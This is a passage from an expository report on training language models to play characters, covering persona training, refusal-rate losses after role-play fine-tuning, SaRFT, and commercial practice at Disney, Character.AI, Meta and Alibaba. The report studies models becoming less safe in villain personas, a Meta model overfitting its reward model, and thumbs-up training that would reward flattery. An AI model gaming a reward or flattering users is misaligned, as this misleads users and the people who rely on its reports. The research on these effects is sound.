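where $s_0$ is the default prompt, $\theta_0$ the original weights and $\theta$ the weights in training. The table shows how often models mentioned goblins after training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which is very close to the default.

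| Model | Training | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Ordinary | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | With the penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With the penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |

The penalty applied only to the default prompt but also reduced the habit under all the other prompts, as one would expect if the prompts share a default. For a developer who wants one model to play several characters, the penalty looks like an easy way to keep them distinct.

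### Training a lasting character on purpose

Some developers want the opposite. *Open Character Training* sets out to change the default itself, so that an assistant is, say, sarcastic or loving in every conversation without any instruction. It does this in three steps:

1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten statements in the first person, such as one about not being afraid to tease the user gently.
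2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of questions with the constitution in its prompt. The model in training answers the same questions without it. Training then teaches the model to prefer the first answer to its own.
3. The model generates more material about its new character. It writes 10,000 reflections on itself, such as a Wikipedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. It then trains on these texts.

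The second step uses direct preference optimization. Its loss resembles the one for role-aware reasoning, but it compares each answer's probability with what it was before training:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{P(y^+\mid x;\theta)}{P(y^+\mid x;\theta_0)}-\beta\log\frac{P(y^-\mid x;\theta)}{P(y^-\mid x;\theta_0)}\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the larger model's answer, $y^-$ is the model's own earlier answer, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in that loss. The constant $\beta$, here 0.1, is unrelated to the slope above. Because the model never sees the constitution during this step, it has to store the character in its weights.

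To test how firmly the models held their characters, the team told them to stop any role-play and answer as their real selves. A classifier then predicted which of 11 characters had written each reply. Models given a character only through a prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Models trained on a character stayed in it most reliably on average. Steering, which adds a pattern of activity to the network while it runs, preserved the character well in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B.

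In another test, the original model answered a question in its usual neutral voice, and the trained model had to continue when the user said "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 if it recognises every character correctly, was 0.95 for Llama and 0.86 for Qwen after all three steps. Without the third step, in which the model writes about itself, the scores were 0.79 and 0.66. This step evidently helped the model keep its character when the conversation had started without it.

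GLM 4.5 Air also judged the trained models' replies more coherent than those of prompted models in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. But it had also written the answers used to train the models, so it may have favored its own style.

Training also changed traits that the constitution did not mention. When choosing between pairs of traits from a list of about 150, a model trained to be loving also avoided arrogance. Training on the loving constitution raised the average correlation between the three models' trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87.

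A company wants this robustness in its own assistant, but it could be a problem for a user who wants to talk to a different character. If a sarcastic assistant stays sarcastic when told to be itself, it may also play Eleanor Whitfield as sarcastic. The tests don't show whether this happens, because the models were told to stop acting and were never given a new character to play.

### The cost in general ability

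The evil models described above scored almost the same on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as they did before fine-tuning, while training on merely incorrect advice lowered the scores. A model can therefore acquire an unpleasant character without becoming much less capable.

Lu and colleagues compared role-playing models with the models they started from on nine general tests, including mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. These are the averages:

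| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Humanish-Llama 3.1 8B | 49.91 | 50.59 |
| Peach 9B | 45.27 | 42.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on RoleMRC | 38.09 | 42.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on RoleMRC | 50.16 | 49.83 |

They conclude that every role-playing model except Peach kept its general abilities. Their own Qwen model lost 0.33 points after supervised fine-tuning, too little to matter, then gained 1.14 points in preference training. CharacterGLM 6B gained a point, but on only five of the tests. On MMLU, both it and its base model scored about what guessing would give, so it had little ability there to lose.

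The averages also obscure some losses. Peach's score on competition mathematics fell from 29.98 to 18.40. The Llama model trained on RoleMRC fell from 17.78 to 12.78 on the same test and lost about four points on MMLU. It gained 25 points on instruction following, which accounts for most of its overall improvement. Half of the model's training examples were general instructions with no role-play, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of role-play. Meta's assistant, built on the same base model, averaged 49.91. A developer who starts from a base model and trains it mainly for role-play misses much of the improvement that ordinary assistant training would have brought.

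*Open Character Training* reports little or no loss on five tests, except with a deliberately malicious character. That character lowered Llama's MMLU score from 67.4 to 53.9, probably because its constitution included an instruction to give misleading answers. But both benign characters also lowered Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 54.7 to about 47 or 48. That drop is far larger than the margin of error, so the results for the benign characters are not quite as good as the paper suggests.

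### The cost in safety

The clearest side effect of training a model on one character is that it refuses fewer harmful requests. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct separately on each of 95 characters from RoleBench. The original model refused 98.5% of a standard set of harmful requests, while the 95 fine-tuned models refused 74.8% on average.

The drop depended on the character. The model trained as Freddy Krueger refused only 23.5% of the requests, and the one trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The Stephen Hawking model refused 88.9% and the Queen Catherine model 94.0%. Most of RoleBench consists of ordinary questions answered in character, so the villains' models became less safe without being trained on requests for help with crimes. Training on a character's manner of speaking affected other behavior,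 as training on the evil trait did.

Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy called SaRFT, which first looks for risky training examples. It gives the original model the character's profile and computes how likely the model is to produce the training response. It then does the same with the profile and an added instruction to ignore safety. The method compares each probability with the model's probability under no prompt at all, but this term is the same on both sides and cancels, so an example counts as risky if

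$$P_{\text{unsafe}}(y\mid x)>P_{\text{role}}(y\mid x)$$

An example counts as risky if the response looks more like something an unsafe version of the character would write. 40% of Krueger's examples and 20% of Hawking's were risky. The model still trains on all the examples, but a penalty keeps its behaviour on the risky ones close to the original model's.

The table compares several methods on ten characters. The role-play score measures how much wording the model's answers share with RoleBench's reference answers, and the refusal rate is an average over three sets of harmful requests.

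| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Role-play score | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.50 | 95.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.62 | 73.0% |
| SafeInstr | 27.14 | 76.7% |
| SPPFT | 27.09 | 78.1% |
| SaRFT's penalty on random examples | 25.64 | 82.9% |
| SaRFT | 26.91 | 87.1% |
| ROSE | 23.67 | 94.5% |

SafeInstr and SPPFT, two existing methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning, recovered little of what the model had lost. ROSE, which changes only how the trained model generates its replies, restored almost all the refusals but lost more than half of the improvement in role-play. SaRFT balanced the two best. However, applying its penalty to randomly chosen examples produced about 70% of its gain in refusals, so most of the benefit comes from keeping the model close to its original behaviour, and less from choosing the right examples.

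Ordinary fine-tuning did less damage to the other two models in the study. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 94.3% to 81.3% and Gemma 2 9B from 98.1% to 91.4%. SaRFT brought them back to 92.0% and 95.2%, respectively. All the models had fewer than ten billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

### Why a trait can spread when role-playing skill does not

A simplified model shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose a language model gives each possible response a score, and the response's probability is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$:

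$$\text{score}(y\mid x,C)=g(y\mid x,C)+\tau\,b(y)$$

Here $g$ measures how well the response fits the message $x$ and the profile $C$. The function $b$ is 1 for a flattering response and 0 for any other, and $\tau$ is the strength of the trait.

Training on a flatterer can fit the data by raising $\tau$ alone. If $\tau$ rises by 4, the odds of a flattering response over a plain one are multiplied by $e^4$, or about 55, for every character, not just the flatterer. But the model gets no better or worse at using a character's profile. For example, if one line for Eleanor Whitfield places her childhood in Portland and an equally flattering one places it in Boston, their relative probability depends only on $g$, which has not changed.

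Real training will change $g$ as well, but there is some evidence that the two are partly separate inside a model. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* replaced parts of a trained model's internal activity with that of the original model. Habits that spread widely depended mainly on activity at the tokens that open the assistant's reply, which are the same in every conversation. Habits that stayed with one prompt depended more on activity at the prompt itself, where a character profile also goes.

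A model can also get better at using a profile without any training. In their work on memory-driven role-playing, Wang and colleagues divide this skill into four parts: relying on the description rather than the name, picking out the details that matter at the moment, staying within what the character knows, and turning all this into a natural reply. They reorganized each profile by traits and typical situations, and told the model to work through the four parts in order. The average score rose from 6.91 to 7.29 out of 10 for Qwen3 0.6B and from 7.95 to 8.12 for Qwen3 8B. This method doesn't change the model's weights, so it leaves any traits stored in them unchanged.

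A developer who trains a model on one character and then asks it to play Whitfield therefore has two faults to look for. Whitfield may forget Portland, which a better prompt might fix. Or she may remember Portland but flatter everyone she meets, which may require a change to the training.

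## A studio's few characters and a platform's millions: commercial practice in 2026

A film studio that trains a model to play one of its characters has no reason to ask that model to play anyone else. The studio loses nothing if the training fails to generalise, and it can afford to spend heavily on fidelity. A platform whose users invent the characters can't train a model for each one, such as Eleanor Whitfield, because her author may want to talk to her a minute after finishing writing her.

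Disney has shown how much a studio worries about its characters. In September 2025 it sent a cease and desist letter to Character.AI, a service where users create characters and talk to them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), Disney was concerned about lasting damage to its brand as well as money. (Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, when Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of its technology, according to The A.V. Club's *Disney bidding on scraps of bankrupt AI company*, and in December it announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction.)

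### The training steps in Disney's patent

Disney applied for US patent 12,792,969 in April 2024 and received it on November 10, 2026. Nebula's *Disney patents method for training AI characters to speak in character* reproduces the first of its 20 claims, which sets out these steps:

1. The system trains a model on data about the character's world, which produces a dialogue model.
2. The dialogue model generates conversations. The system uses them to train it to avoid hallucinations, undesirable expressions or both.
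3. This "guardrailed" model generates more conversations. The system trains it on the basis of these and of data about how the character interacts with people.
4. The resulting model answers a scripted question, and the system scores the answer. If the score is too low, training continues. If it is high enough, the system approves the model for conversations with people.

The claim covers one character at a time. But two characters from the same film share a world, so a studio could presumably reuse the first two steps and repeat only the last two for each new character.

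Disney's system teaches the model what to avoid before it teaches the character, and this order carries a risk. Character-LLM instead mixed its protective scenes with the rest of the training data. Zhao and colleagues found that training on a character's manner of speaking can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Disney's third step could undo part of the second in the same way, and the scripted questions would then have to reveal the damage. If the system asked the same questions after every round of training, the model could also learn to answer those without improving on others.

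The patent claim does not specify a base model, an amount of data or a passing score, and a patent is not evidence that Disney uses the method. Disney's newest robots, three small *Star Wars* characters, may or may not use the method. Disney's announcement, *Meet the Anzellans* (Moss, 2026), describes them as thinking for themselves in real time. TechSpot's *Disney's new Star Wars robots use AI to react to guests* (2026) adds that they cannot go off-script, as one would expect from a company so protective of its characters.

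A studio may not need to train a model for each character. Vincent and seven co-authors (2023) adapted language models to use notes about films and their characters. These models predicted a character's lines about as well as models fine-tuned on that character's past dialogue, and they also worked for characters with no past dialogue. Sturgeon and colleagues, by contrast, found that fine-tuned personas fitted their characters much better than prompted ones. The results are compatible because Vincent's models were trained to use descriptions and Sturgeon's prompted model was not. Predicting the next line is also an easier test than staying in character when a child asks something unexpected.

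### What Character.AI has disclosed

Character.AI describes its method only in outline. In *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026), a company post mainly about pictures, it says that it post-trains open models "across our stack, including chat", meaning that it trains them further after pre-training. It gives speed, lower cost and control as its reasons. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* dates the shift towards open-source models to 2025. It also describes Lorebook, a 2026 feature that lets creators attach places, history and backstories to a character. These details give the model more information about the character without changing the model's weights.

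*Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models* (Pinkston, 2025) summarises an earlier company post. Character.AI used supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, together with a method that prepares a model to run on lower-precision numbers. The company reports that, in tests, the new models increased time on the platform by 22% and sessions by 13%, and that users rated 60% more messages positively. These figures measure how much people enjoyed the service, and they could rise even if characters drifted away from their profiles.

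Some users disliked a later set of models, Pipsqueak 2. One told 404 Media that the new model seemed generic and often narrated action without joining in the dialogue (*Lobotomized Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*). In May 2026 the company released a temporary alternative in response to complaints about dialogue and repetition, and PiunikaWeb (2026) described the reaction as mixed. Complaints are a poor measure of quality, since satisfied users seldom write in. But they illustrate a weakness of sharing one model among all characters, since a flaw in its weights can affect all of them at once.

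### What Meta measured

Meta has published much more about a similar service. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. All the released versions have 70 billion weights and start from Llama 3.1.

Conversations with each version of the model supply training data for the next. Software picks a varied sample in which no character accounts for more than 3% of the conversations. Annotators then read a character's description and a conversation, and choose the more engaging of two replies. In separate sessions, they gently provoke the character, mark any reply that contradicts its description, and write a better one if both replies do.

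A reward model learns to predict the annotators' choices. Its loss, which has the same form as the one for role-aware reasoning, trains it to score the chosen reply above the rejected one. If the chosen reply scores 2 points higher, the reward model gives that choice a probability of 88%. Its input includes the character's instructions, so it can learn that a joke suits one character and not another. Supervised fine-tuning then uses the highest-scoring replies, and reinforcement learning trains the role-playing model to write replies that score higher.

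Meta tested each public version by assigning users at random to the new or the current model for a week. It measured breadth (how regularly people used the service) and depth (how much they used it, if they used it at all). Seven of eight new versions improved on both, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

Depth alone can mislead. Suppose 100 people try the old model, and half send 10 messages a week while the other half send 30, for an average of 20. If a new model drives away half of the lighter users and changes nothing else, the average among the remaining 75 rises to 23.3. Depth has risen by 17%, although nobody is sending more messages. Breadth would fall, so it helps that Meta reports both. Some of the improvement also had little to do with playing characters, since letting users request pictures raised breadth by 1.7%.

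Version 12, the one failure, was overfitted to the reward model. On users' conversations, the reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, yet depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use also rose sharply. Nie and colleagues now treat a rate above 65% as a warning.

The team also tried to learn from users' thumbs-up reactions. Users tend to give these at the end of a conversation, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up would learn to flatter. The team therefore used predicted reactions only to help choose examples for fine-tuning. A model that played the impatient Whitfield faithfully might still earn few thumbs-up.

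Meta's closest measure of fidelity is the share of replies that violate the character's instructions, as judged by a language model. In mildly provocative conversations, it fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. On a broader set of tests, it was still about 16% in version 15. Nie and colleagues conclude that training for engagement need not conflict with following instructions. But their annotators were correcting violations directly, so the result does not show that training for engagement alone would reduce them.

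The published results do not include a violation rate for Llama before this training, and they do not separate characters in the training data from new ones. Because users keep creating characters, the public tests must have included many that the model had not seen in training. The training also weakened other abilities. Version 7 scored 50.5% on competition mathematics, compared with 68.0% for Meta's general assistant of the same size, and 84.8% on following general instructions, compared with 87.5%.

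Chai, another role-play service, relies on users' preferences even more directly. A team member told Latent Space that about five researchers evaluate 20 to 50 models a day by which ones users find more engaging. Chai can find a popular model quickly this way, but the results don't show whether the model follows a character profile.

### Renting a role-playing model

Alibaba sells access to role-playing models that take the character entirely from the prompt. These were the limits and prices in April 2026, according to documentation from Qwen, Alibaba's family of models:

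| Model | Longest input, in tokens | Longest reply, in tokens | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen-plus-character | 30,000 | 4,000 | $0.50 | $1.40 |
| qwen-flash-character | 8,000 | 4,096 | $0.05 | $0.40 |
| qwen-plus-character-ja | 7,680 | 512 | $0.50 | $1.40 |

The developer describes the character's identity, personality, relationships and manner of speech in a message that precedes the conversation. Qwen's example is Jiang Rang, a mischievous schoolboy who plays Go and is falling in love with the user. An opening line can show how he talks. The developer's software sends this profile and the conversation so far with every request. When the conversation gets too long, Qwen recommends sending only the profile and the latest turns. The replies would still reflect that Jiang Rang plays Go, but they might not reflect what the user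 told him an hour ago.

Some habits are hard to remove without retraining the model. The models often put actions in parentheses, so the documentation explains how to ban every token that contains a parenthesis. In the sample reply that follows, the model still describes an action, leaning over the user's desk, but marks it with asterisks.

Adding Whitfield to this service requires no training run, only a profile. If the profile takes up 750 tokens, and each message and each reply takes up 30, then a conversation of $n$ exchanges uses this many input tokens:

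$$750n + 30n^2$$

The squared term arises because the growing conversation is sent again with each exchange. Over 100 exchanges, the input totals 375,000 tokens, of which the profile accounts for only a fifth. With the 3,000 tokens of replies, that costs about 19 cents on qwen-plus-character and 2 cents on qwen-flash-character. Qwen offers caching, which can reduce the cost of repeated text.

The documentation explains how to use the models, but not how Alibaba trained them or how faithfully they play their characters. A developer would have to test them against an ordinary Qwen model given the same character profile to find out whether the special training helps.

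### Buying a profile for a few yuan

The third option is to give a general assistant a long character profile, and a small trade in these profiles has developed in China. DoNews' *这届年轻人，花钱“手搓”AI人设* (2026), an October article about young people who pay for hand-made AI personas, describes a user named Xiaoxuan who collected several hundred ready-made profiles. She found the popular ones too alike, so she began to order her own. She has tried them with DeepSeek, Doubao, Gemini and ChatGPT, and finds DeepSeek the most human.

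One buyer pays 5 to 8 yuan, about a dollar, for a custom profile, which usually arrives in two or three days. A rush order or exclusive rights doubles the price. The seller asks her about names, whether the character's thoughts should appear, and how the story should open. Sellers generally charge less than 10 yuan per thousand Chinese characters of text. Some buyers want to talk to an original character they already have, and may have previously commissioned drawings or stories about it.

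The trade shows that people will pay for a better description when they cannot change the model. But nobody in the article measures fidelity, and one buyer's preference for DeepSeek is not a comparison of models. Game makers use descriptions too. Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview* explains how people who build their own *Fortnite* games can write personas for characters that talk through a language model.

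A model can still drift from the description it was given. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) tested models after conversations of different lengths and found that they followed the persona less faithfully as the conversation went on, returning to the way they behave without one. The description may also be incomplete. Park, Park and Lim (2025), in *CharacterGPT*, a project from the streaming company SOOP and Korea University, note that software often omits backstory and relationships when it extracts a character's description. A careful human author could avoid such gaps, but a longer description would not necessarily prevent the drift.

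### The price of one more character

Disney has not published its training costs, but Character-LLM's training run gives a rough idea. It took an hour on eight A100 chips, which would cost around $12 at about $1.50 per chip-hour, the price implied by Li and colleagues' costs. This estimate excludes the work of making and checking the data.

| Approach | Added cost of a new character | Evidence of fidelity that companies have published |
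|---|---|---|
| A model trained for each character | Data, testing and a training run; about $12 of computing for a small model | None from Disney |
| A shared role-playing model | Writing a profile | Meta's violation rates; only engagement figures from Character.AI |
| A general model with a custom profile | 5 to 8 yuan if someone else writes it | None for the profiles on sale |

At $12 each, training a million characters would cost $12 million. Adapters like Neeko's would keep storage manageable, but the platform would still need training data for every character and a new training run whenever an author changed something important.

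Training can pay for itself if the character is popular. A model trained on the character doesn't need the 750-token profile, which costs $0.000375 per reply at qwen-plus-character's full input price. The saving covers a $12 training run after 32,000 replies. A famous film character might reach that number in a day, while Whitfield's author would need 320 conversations of 100 exchanges each. Reserving a chip for Whitfield's model would also cost about $35 a day, whether or not anyone used it.
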